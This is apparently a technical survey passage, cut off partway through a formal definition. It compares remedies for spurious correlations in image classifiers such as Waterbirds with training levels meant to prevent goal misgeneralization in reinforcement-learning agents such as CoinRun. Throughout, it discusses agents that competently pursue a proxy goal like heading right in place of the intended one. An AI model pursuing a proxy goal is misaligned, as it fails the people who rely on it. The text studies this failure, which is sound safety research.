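# Training environments that separate a proxy goal from the intended goal, compared with minority-group data for classifiers

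## Spurious cues, proxy goals and the proposed comparison

A machine-learning system can do well in training for the wrong reason. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. Similarly, an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment, may pursue a goal that merely accompanies the one its designer intended. The problem stays hidden until the system meets a situation where the feature no longer accompanies the right answer, or the agent's goal no longer accompanies the intended one.

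Researchers who correct a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature usually start from the few training examples in which that feature points to the wrong answer. Designers of agents can similarly add a few training situations in which the intended goal and its proxy call for different behaviour. It is less clear whether this works for agents as it does for classifiers. The question matters in practice because reinforcement learning, which trains agents through reward, can produce agents that stay coherent and goal-directed in environments they never encountered in training, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Developers of frontier AI systems now use reinforcement learning in more than one stage of training.

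### Classifiers and the Waterbirds photographs

In supervised classification, a developer collects examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the correct category. The model guesses a label for every input, and a loss function gives the guess a score that is low when the model favours the right label and high when it favours a wrong one. Standard training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all examples, and this average does not depend on why the model got an example right.

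A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a standard test case. They took photographs from an existing bird collection and labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either open water or forest. The bird's type is the label and the background is the spurious cue. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

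Each combination of label and cue makes a group, so Waterbirds has four. *ExMap* (2024) reports that 3,498 of the 4,795 training images show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. The last two are the minority groups, in which cue and label do not go together in the usual way. They contain 240 images, or 5% of the total.

A model that ignores the bird and reads only the background labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%) but gets all 240 minority images wrong. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue it handles worst, because average accuracy can be high even when the model has learned nothing about birds. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) states more generally that if the minority makes up a fraction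 λ of the data, a predictor that uses only the spurious feature has an average accuracy of 1 − λ and a worst-group accuracy of 0.

### Agents and CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of correct answers. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, in practice a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. The evaluator is the person, program or other model that assigns the reward, or the labels in the case of a classifier.

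Many environments have a large number of configurations, called levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to test how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and every training episode draws one level. The agent's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles on the way that kill the character on contact. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

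The intended goal in the game, meaning what the designer wants the agent to pursue, is to collect the coin. But an agent that just heads for the right end of the level also collects the coin every time. Heading right is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in most training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a version of the game in which the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. They trained agents with the coin always against the right-hand wall, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. They also moved some of the coins during training, which changed what the agents learned.

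A level with a moved coin can be a disambiguating level, one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call it a distinguishing level and give an exact definition. Write V(π; θ) for the return that policy π can expect in level θ under the intended goal. The regret of the policy in that level is the best attainable return minus the return it actually gets:

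G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, for a chosen margin C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret greater than C. Other policies that are best for the proxy may still incur no penalty on a distinguishing level. For example, if the coin is moved to the ground halfway along the level, an agent that runs right along the ground picks it up by accident and loses nothing, while an agent that happens to jump at that spot misses it.

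The disambiguating share, α, is the fraction of training levels that are disambiguating. In Cobbe and colleagues' original CoinRun, α is zero.

### Incompetence, bad rewards and goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that was rewarded for the intended goal in training competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. Two other failures also lead to bad behaviour but need different treatment.

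An agent that runs into an enemy or gets stuck behind a crate in an unfamiliar CoinRun level lacks the skill to complete it. An agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin still has the skill but uses it for the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show this difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the bot into repeated penalties, and scored worse than if it had stood still. Safety researchers worry more about competent failures than incompetent ones because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing.

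Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal describes its behaviour. Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. They do not claim that the network represents a goal internally or wants anything. Langosco and colleagues also rely on behaviour. Their statistical test counts a policy as goal-directed if a model of agents optimizing some reward predicts its movements better than a model of unoptimized devices does.

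The reward itself can also be wrong. If CoinRun's designer had awarded 10 points for touching the right-hand wall, an agent that skipped the coin would still get full marks. Exploiting a wrongly specified reward like this is called specification gaming. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent scores badly on it once the situation changes. Shah and colleagues describe the difference in terms of feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization, because several goals fit everything the agent saw in training. Extra levels that move the coin can therefore help only if the reward is for collecting it, because each missed coin then lowers the return, which training can act on.

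### The mapping

With both vocabularies in place, the proposed comparison fits in a small table.

| Classifier | In Waterbirds | Agent | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Type of bird | Intended goal | Collect the coin |
| Spurious cue | Background | Proxy goal | Head for the right end |
| Minority example | Waterbird on land, landbird on water | Disambiguating level | Level with the coin elsewhere |
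| Minority share | 5% of images | Disambiguating share α | Share of training levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the worst of four groups | Return on disambiguating levels | Points earned when the coin lies elsewhere |

Earlier work has drawn this comparison in both directions. Shah and colleagues suggest viewing spurious correlations in image classification as cases of goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that tended to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, as though its goal were to detect rulers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the group framework of Sagawa and colleagues to agents that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, a text cue accompanies the factual questions that call for a search. The paper then tests whether adding that cue to a mathematics question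 makes the agent search instead of compute.

The comparison is inexact in places. The intended goal covers every situation the agent might meet, so it corresponds to the rule behind the labels ("go by the bird"). The label of a single example is closer to the reward in a single level. A proxy goal also differs from a cue because it is something to aim at, not just a feature of the input. In CoinRun, the cue is the right end of the level, and the proxy goal is to get there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning in classifiers but concerns shortcut reward functions.

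The performance measures also differ. A wrong label on a waterbird in a forest is consistent with reliance on the background, and a comparison with waterbirds on water can strengthen the evidence. A return of zero on a moved-coin level is harder to interpret, since the agent may have ignored the coin or died on the way to it. Langosco and colleagues therefore count deaths and stuck agents separately from agents that reach the end without the coin. Anyone who uses return as the counterpart of worst-group accuracy also needs to separate these outcomes.

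Comparing the standard versions of Waterbirds and CoinRun can also mislead, because 5% of the images in Waterbirds are minority images, while the original CoinRun has no levels that separate reaching the coin from reaching the wall. The original CoinRun corresponds to a version of Waterbirds, described in *AIM* (2025), in which every training bird appears on its usual background. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) stresses that a spurious correlation can be perfect in this way. The training data then give no reason to prefer the bird to the background or the coin to the wall. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this problem goal-environment ambiguity when it affects agents. Standard Waterbirds is more comparable to a version of CoinRun in which a few coins have been moved.

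Finally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the intended goal in disambiguating levels, and they note that work on spurious correlations makes a parallel assumption about its data. This is harmless in Waterbirds, because a gull in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird and is labelled as one. The assumption is stronger for agents, because some goals don't determine what the agent should do in the cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal.

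### Three jobs of minority data

Minority examples serve three separate purposes in a classifier's training data, and the levels used to train an agent might serve one of them but not another.

Minority-group examples and disambiguating levels both ensure that relying on the cue worsens training performance. The background-only model makes 240 training errors on Waterbirds but none on the harsher edition. An agent that plays ordinary levels perfectly and pursues the proxy everywhere loses, on average, α times its average regret on the disambiguating levels in training return. With a 10-point coin and α at 5%, this is at most half a point per episode. When α is zero, the agent loses no return, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the general point that non-distinguishing levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy as well as possible. Even when α is above zero, a reduction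 in return does not guarantee that training will correct the behavior.

Training methods can also give minority examples more weight. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of doing this. Reweighting draws examples from all groups equally often. Subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimization, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. *Just Train Twice* (2021) needs no group labels for its training examples. It trains a model briefly, collects the examples that model gets wrong, and repeats them in a second round of training. The closest method for agents is regret-based environment design, in which a second program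 looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and presents them more often.

All the classifier methods on that list need some minority examples, since weighting an empty group has no effect. Agents may have an advantage because a level generator can keep producing new levels, while a photograph collection is fixed. But this advantage comes from control over the generator and has little to do with agents as such. Sagawa and colleagues could paste as many gulls into forests as they liked, but they could not create new examples this way for their dataset of celebrity portraits. A CoinRun generator that always puts the coin on the right will never produce a level that separates reaching the coin from moving right, whatever the seed.

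Minority examples and disambiguating levels also let researchers measure how much a model relies on a spurious cue or proxy goal. Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set. In the validation and test sets, they placed half of each bird type on each background, because at the training proportions the rare groups would have had too few images for a reliable estimate. Such measurements can also guide development. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, for example, choose among their trained models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Neither use requires minority examples in the training set. In the original CoinRun experiment, agents trained without any disambiguating levels and encountered moved coins only in testing, which can expose a proxy goal but does not remove it.

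## What minority-group examples do in training a classifier

Waterbirds contains 240 minority training images that should discourage a classifier from relying on the background, but a network trained in the ordinary way on all of them still relies on it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it labelled all 4,795 training images correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Including minority examples in the training set is therefore not enough, because their weight in the loss and how the network fits them also matter.

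### The price of relying on the background

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it has no upper limit for confident wrong answers. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 1.6% show waterbirds, so a classifier that uses only the background does best by giving "landbird" a probability of 98.4% on land. Of the 1,241 images with a water background, 14.8% show landbirds, so it does best by giving "waterbird" a probability of 85.2% on water. Its average loss is then 0.17, more than two thirds lower than the 0.54 of a classifier that ignores the image and uses only the fact that 77% of the birds are landbirds.

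The background-only classifier has a loss of 4.15 on each image of a waterbird on land, about 260 times its loss on a landbird on land. But there are only 56 such waterbird images, and together they add just 0.05 to the average loss. Even recognizing every bird perfectly would lower the average by at most 0.17. This affects the order in which a network learns. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network may learn the easy cue first and keep relying on it until it has trained for long enough.

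When a network cannot fit every training image, it fails to fit the minority images. Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a single pass through Waterbirds and got 93.8% average test accuracy, but only 6.7% in the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which also keeps a network from fitting every image, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%.

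A classifier can rely on the cue even when the training algorithm is working correctly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on the cue and its test loss. This implies that the cue can improve predictions on new data that resemble the training data, which is the performance that average loss measures.

### Memorized exceptions

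A network with enough capacity can drive its loss to zero on all 240 minority images without learning about birds, even though the background gives the wrong answer on every one of them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) shows why. An overparameterized model, meaning one larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly, can fit a minority image through details that belong only to that image, such as noise in its features. The paper informally calls this memorizing, and it doesn't change how the model treats other images.

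For Waterbirds, the team passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on random combinations of the resulting features, varying the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally. With 90 combinations, the classifier misclassified 17.7% of its worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. Classifiers large enough to make no training errors misclassified at least 42.4% of the worst group in testing. The pattern was stronger on CelebA's celebrity portraits, where the label is blond hair and the cue is gender. Widening the network raised the worst-group test error from 25.6% to above 60%. Average error fell in both cases, so a developer who watched only the average would have preferred the larger models.

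The explanation turns on how much each solution has to memorize. A network that reads the background has 240 exceptions to memorize. A network that reads the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to make out, whatever the background. If there are more than 240 of those, the background is the cheaper route to a perfect training score. In a simplified linear model, the paper makes this exact. Among all the models that fit the training data, training converges to the one with the smallest weights, and every memorized example adds to the weights. With n training examples, of which n_min belong to the minority, the squared size of the weights satisfies

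‖w_cue‖² ≤ a + b · n_min for some model that uses only the cue,

‖w_core‖² ≥ c · n for every model that uses only the real feature,

where a, b and c are positive constants. The second bound grows with the whole dataset because the real feature in this model is noisy, so a fixed fraction of all examples needs memorizing. Once n_min is small enough relative to n, the cue wins. The accompanying theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a sufficiently overparameterized model, against less than one quarter for a model with no capacity to memorize. It assumes a minority of at most 1 in 2,001, far below the 5% in Waterbirds, so it establishes the mechanism but doesn't predict the Waterbirds figures.

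In simulations with 3,000 artificial examples, large models did worse on the worst group only when the minority was small and the cue was less noisy than the real feature. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did best.

Later work has softened the conclusion about model size. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models of several sizes and found that larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were also balanced appropriately during training. Large models can therefore avoid memorization, depending on the data and the training recipe. But because memorization remains possible, a perfect training score on the minority images is weak evidence of which feature the network uses.

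### Balancing the groups

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 56 images in each. Each background then has equal numbers of each type of bird, so the background carries no information about the label. A network that relied on the background would have to memorize half the images to fit the training set.

Reweighting achieves the same balance without deleting any images, by weighting each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The background-only classifier had an unweighted loss of 0.17, but with these weights its loss can't go below 0.69, the same as random guessing.

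In principle, reweighting and subsampling pose the same problem. They give different results when the network can fit every training example, because a loss close to zero stays close to zero when reweighting multiplies it by 62. In the linear analysis of Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting leaves the final solution of an overparameterized model unchanged. Subsampling changes it by removing majority images that a model classifying by the bird would otherwise have to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, while the best reweighted model, a small one trained on all the images, had 25.6%.

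Reweighting can still work if the developer stops training early enough or penalizes large weights. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it trains faster, depends less on these settings and stays stable in long runs.

Both methods need a group label for every training image, so someone must record the background as well as the bird. A variant balances only the classes, waterbird and landbird, and needs no group labels for training. But reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they instead kept all the data and drew from the smaller class more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a dataset of online comments collapsed during long training. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on minority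 images that are repeated many times.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, although a small group is not always a hard one. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, sets them from the losses themselves. Write L_g(w) for the average loss on the training images of group g when the network has weights w. Group DRO solves

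min over w of max over g of L_g(w),

so that only the group with the largest loss counts. Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to one. At each step it draws an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the example's loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the network in proportion to q_g. Groups with a high loss gain influence until the network improves on them.

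Fixed weights can't always reproduce the group DRO solution. In a small counterexample from the Waterbirds paper, that solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0. The methods also differ in practice. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the cue is the presence of negation words, reweighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, and group DRO scored 77.7%.

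Memorization also undermines group DRO. If every training image already has a loss near zero, so does the worst group, and the method has nothing left to correct. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%. The penalty prevents the network from fitting every training image, so the training objective affects which images it gets right.

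A further adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This makes up for the larger gap between training and test performance in small groups. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image, though the labels can be rough. In one CelebA experiment, the developers replaced gender with the related attribute of wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with exact labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) handle missing labels by training against the worst-case assignment of unlabelled examples to groups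 that is consistent with the known labels and estimated group sizes.

### Using a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* needs no group labels in training because it uses the tendency it is meant to correct. The first model is trained briefly, and the images it misclassifies are repeated in the second model's training data. If the first model relies only on the background, these are exactly the minority images. In the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, the first stage on Waterbirds lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data, and the number of repeats ranged from 4 to 100.

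The method depends on stopping the first model's training at the right moment. Lokhande and colleagues point out that overfitting the first model spoils the second stage. In the extreme case, a network that has memorized the whole training set makes no mistakes on it and so identifies no minority images.

Choosing when to stop training still requires some group labels in the validation set. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy over four datasets fell by 19.7 points (from 74.1%) for *Just Train Twice*, 15.6 points for ordinary training, and 10.4 points for group subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

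### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far change how the whole network trains. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) starts from the observation that an ordinarily trained network has already learned features of both the bird and the background. The trouble then lies in how the last layer, which turns features into a label, weighs them. The procedure has three steps:

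1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the features of a much smaller set of images in which all groups are equally common.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this step as an ordinary logistic regression.

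Only the small balanced set needs group labels. The last layer also has far fewer adjustable weights than the whole network, so it can memorize less. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, list this limited capacity among the method's advantages.

The method can only reweigh features that reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer. They retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

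### How the remedies compare

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) includes a comparison to read alongside the older results. The figures are worst-group test accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent.

| Method | Group labels needed for training | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | Jo and colleagues, 2025 |
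|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.7 | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| Subsampling | Every image | – | 89.1 | – |
| Reweighting | Every image | 88.0 | 87.6 | – |
| Group DRO | Every image | 91.4 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| *Just Train Twice* | None | – | 85.6 | 83.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Small balanced set | – | – | 90.2 |

The 85.5% for ordinary training is unusually high. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, with batches as small as two images, and picked the best by worst-group validation accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also selected by worst-group accuracy but searched far fewer settings. The wider search probably explains much of the difference. If so, careful tuning can provide part of the benefit that papers credit to a remedy, and *Just Train Twice* adds almost nothing to a well-tuned baseline on this dataset. Subsampling still adds 3.6 points.

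By 2025, the leading methods performed about equally well on standard Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues report 90.8% for their method, within a point of both group DRO and last-layer retraining. Qiao and colleagues call last-layer retraining the state of the art in various settings. Their own method uses the small group-labelled set to choose weights for a larger unlabelled one, then retrains the last layer on the weighted data. It scores 1.0 point higher on average than the best rival using the same number of group labels. Recent work has focused on using fewer labels and on harder test conditions than the original ones.

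### How much minority data is enough

Waterbirds fixes the minority at 5%. Liu and colleagues report results at other levels, using two datasets in which the ratio of minority to majority images is adjustable. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually appears in its own colour, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10, each object category usually has its own kind of image noise. The figures are percentage accuracies on test sets in which all groups are equally common, so they are averages over groups, not worst-group accuracies.

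| Dataset and method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ordinary training | 35.2 | 52.1 | 65.9 | 82.2 |
| Colored MNIST, *Just Train Twice* | 53.0 | 62.9 | 74.2 | 84.0 |
| Colored MNIST, group DRO | 63.1 | 68.8 | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| Colored MNIST, logit correction | 71.3 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 23.1 | 25.8 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, *Just Train Twice* | 24.7 | 26.9 | 33.4 | 42.2 |
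| Corrupted CIFAR-10, group DRO | 33.4 | 38.3 | 45.8 | 57.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, logit correction | 34.6 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 54.6 |

Logit correction, the paper's own method, trains one network to rely on the cue and uses that network's predictions to estimate how common each combination of label and cue is. It then trains a second network to classify the rare combinations with a wider margin of confidence. It also creates extra minority images by blending existing ones with majority images of the same label.

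Accuracy rises steadily in every row, with no clear ratio at which the cue stops mattering (whether agents show such a threshold is a separate question). The number of minority examples needed depends heavily on the task. When they make up 5% of the data, ordinary training reaches 82% accuracy on Colored MNIST but only 39% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The benefit of a remedy also varies by task. As the minority share rises from 0.5% to 5%, Group DRO's lead over ordinary training on Colored MNIST shrinks from 28 points to 2, and the extra data seems to make the method less necessary. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, its lead grows from 10 points to 18, so a remedy there seems to need a certain number of minority images before it can use them well.

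In a dataset of fixed size, raising the ratio also raises the number of minority images, so the sweep can't separate the two effects. Subsampling only removes images from other groups, yet it improves worst-group accuracy, which is some evidence that the minority share matters apart from the number. The number must matter too, because a network can't learn what a waterbird on land looks like from images that barely vary.

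### When the minority itself changes

Most evaluations draw the minority images in the test set from the same source as those in training. Jo and colleagues instead used a version of CelebA in which the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and those in the test set always do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, and that of last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. Both methods had the correct group labels, so training gave blond men their due weight, but the blond men in the training set were not representative of those in the test set.

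On Waterbirds, the team used only waterfowl, such as mallards, as the waterbirds on land in training, and only seabirds, such as gulls, in testing. This change of species lowered group DRO's score by about 2.4 points, from 94.1% on the unshifted data with corrected labels to 91.7%. The drop doesn't appear in a comparison with the original dataset, on which group DRO scored 90.6%, because that dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, which lowers its scores. The size of the drop depends on how much the new minority examples differ from the old ones.

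Their own method prepares for such changes during training. For each image, it searches the surrounding region of the network's internal features for the point with the highest loss, and trains on that point instead. The region is larger for small groups, whose training images are least likely to be representative. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the shifted CelebA to 72.1%, which is 18 points below its result on the original data. The same problem could arise in CoinRun if every moved coin in the training levels lay on the ground and the test levels placed the coins on high platforms.

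## How many training levels must break the correlation

In the classifier experiments, accuracy rose steadily with the share of minority examples, but the same share could work well on one dataset and poorly on another. In the first comparable experiment on agents, Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization in CoinRun became much rarer once just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Later experiments suggest that this figure may not apply generally. Some agents in simple mazes needed about five times that share, and one kept relying on location even when the object it was meant to find was often not in the exact spot the proxy pointed to.

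### Moving 2% of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents on CoinRun, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. In the other training levels, the coin stayed at the right-hand end. Their standard training run lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 generated levels, so a 2% share is about 2,000 levels. They then tested every agent on levels in which the coin was always placed randomly.

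The team counted how often agents died or got stuck on the training levels. On the test levels, it counted goal failures, in which the agent misses the coin and continues to the end. The two rates come from different sets of levels, so they can't be added to get a total failure rate. Both are still useful, because the rate of goal failures could also fall if the agents became clumsier and died on the way.

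Goal failures became much rarer when 2% of CoinRun training levels broke the correlation, and rarer still at higher shares. The original study reported that 2% "greatly improved" generalization and that more randomization helped further, which implies that some agents still ran past some coins at 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later made the stronger claim that 2% was enough to prevent misgeneralization in this game. They also point out that the study tried no smaller share above zero, so the improvement might already begin at 1% or 0.1%.

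### Coins collected by accident

An agent that heads right and ignores the coin still collects many coins, because it runs or jumps into them on the way. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, reports results for an agent trained with every coin at the right-hand end. When tested on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

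The 59% may not show even partial success, because a scripted policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 points fewer. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and to get stuck less often. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

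Their own method raised the rate to 71.70%. It forms two candidate rewards by comparing unrewarded images from the test levels with images from training. A person picks one, and the agent trains further on it. This agent turned back for a coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, yet its overall collection rate was less than 13 points higher. A raw collection rate is easy to misread when ignoring the coin and going after it produce such similar rates.

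The choice of baseline matters too. The scripted policy doesn't try to dodge anything, so it probably dies more often than a trained agent and misses coins beyond the point where it died. Langosco and colleagues instead measured how often an agent would pass through the coin's position if the coin were invisible. This gives the miss rate of an agent that plays normally but ignores the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference between the two baselines, so their 3.63 points are not directly comparable with the earlier results.

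Even the agent trained without any moved coins misgeneralized less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so seeing the coin must have affected its behaviour somewhat, though not enough to make it collect coins reliably. Shah and colleagues ran a similar check on their own CoinRun agent and got nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. The two teams used different training algorithms and coin-placement rules, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

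Agents also collect some moved coins by accident, which weakens the training signal from those levels. If an agent that ignores the coin collects 59% of moved coins in training, as Aligned AI's agent did in testing, it loses reward in 41% of those levels, and some of these losses are deaths unrelated to its goal. If 2% of the training levels have moved coins, ignoring them lowers the agent's average return by at most 0.08 points out of 10. Such a small loss changed the agents' behaviour surprisingly strongly.

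### Many coins near the end

A designer can move most of the coins a short way instead of moving a few a long way. Shah and colleagues built a version of CoinRun in which they set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. They trained agents with the coin in different ranges, each ending at the right-hand edge. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including the left-hand 80%, where no training coin had been. The results are averages over ten training runs.

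The coin was equally likely to be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. About two thirds of the training levels therefore had the coin before the end, compared with 2% or less in the Langosco experiment, but these levels differed much less from the standard layout.

An agent that runs past the coin and never returns loses all 10 points wherever the coin was, but the coin's position affects which goals the levels can rule out. Coins scattered over the whole level can rule out the goal of heading right, and also the goal of heading right and then searching near the wall. Coins in the last fifth can rule out only the first goal, because an agent that searched near the wall would find them. Shah and colleagues' agents learned something broader than their training rewards required.

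Moving the goal a short way worked less well in a maze. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which in the basic version is always in the upper right corner. The mouse learns to go to that corner and ignores cheese anywhere else. The team then let the cheese be anywhere in a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

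The result is surprising if one simply counts levels. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of the region, a region of only two squares puts it outside the exact corner in half the levels, and larger regions do so more often. The share of levels that separate the cheese from the corner is therefore far above 2% at every region size except the first.

However, those levels rule out only the proxy of going to the corner square itself. A mouse that goes to the general area and then looks for cheese nearby does well on all of them, and this looser proxy starts to fail only when the region covers much of the maze. A designer can build levels that rule out one known proxy but not a similar one.

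Neither study tests why nearby coins were enough in CoinRun but nearby cheese was not in the maze. One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent has to cross most of the level, so it comes close to the coin wherever the coin is, while a mouse heading to one corner of the maze may never go near cheese on the other side.

Longer episodes can also give an agent experience that separates the proxy from the intended goal. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point each time a monster catches it without a shield. A shield is useful only while there are monsters. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so an agent could do well by always preferring shields to apples.

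When the same agents played for 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The short-episode agents had received points for apples and never for shields, so their rewards contained the information they needed, but pursuing shields lowered those rewards too little for training to correct it.

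### Why near-optimal training can leave the proxy in place

Abdel Sadek and colleagues put this problem in mathematical form. They define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as a change in the mix of levels between training and deployment. It has five parts, (α, β, C, Λ_train, Λ_deploy):

- Λ_train and Λ_deploy are the probability distributions that supply the levels in training and in deployment.
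- α is the probability of a distinguishing level in training, and β is the probability of one in deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1.
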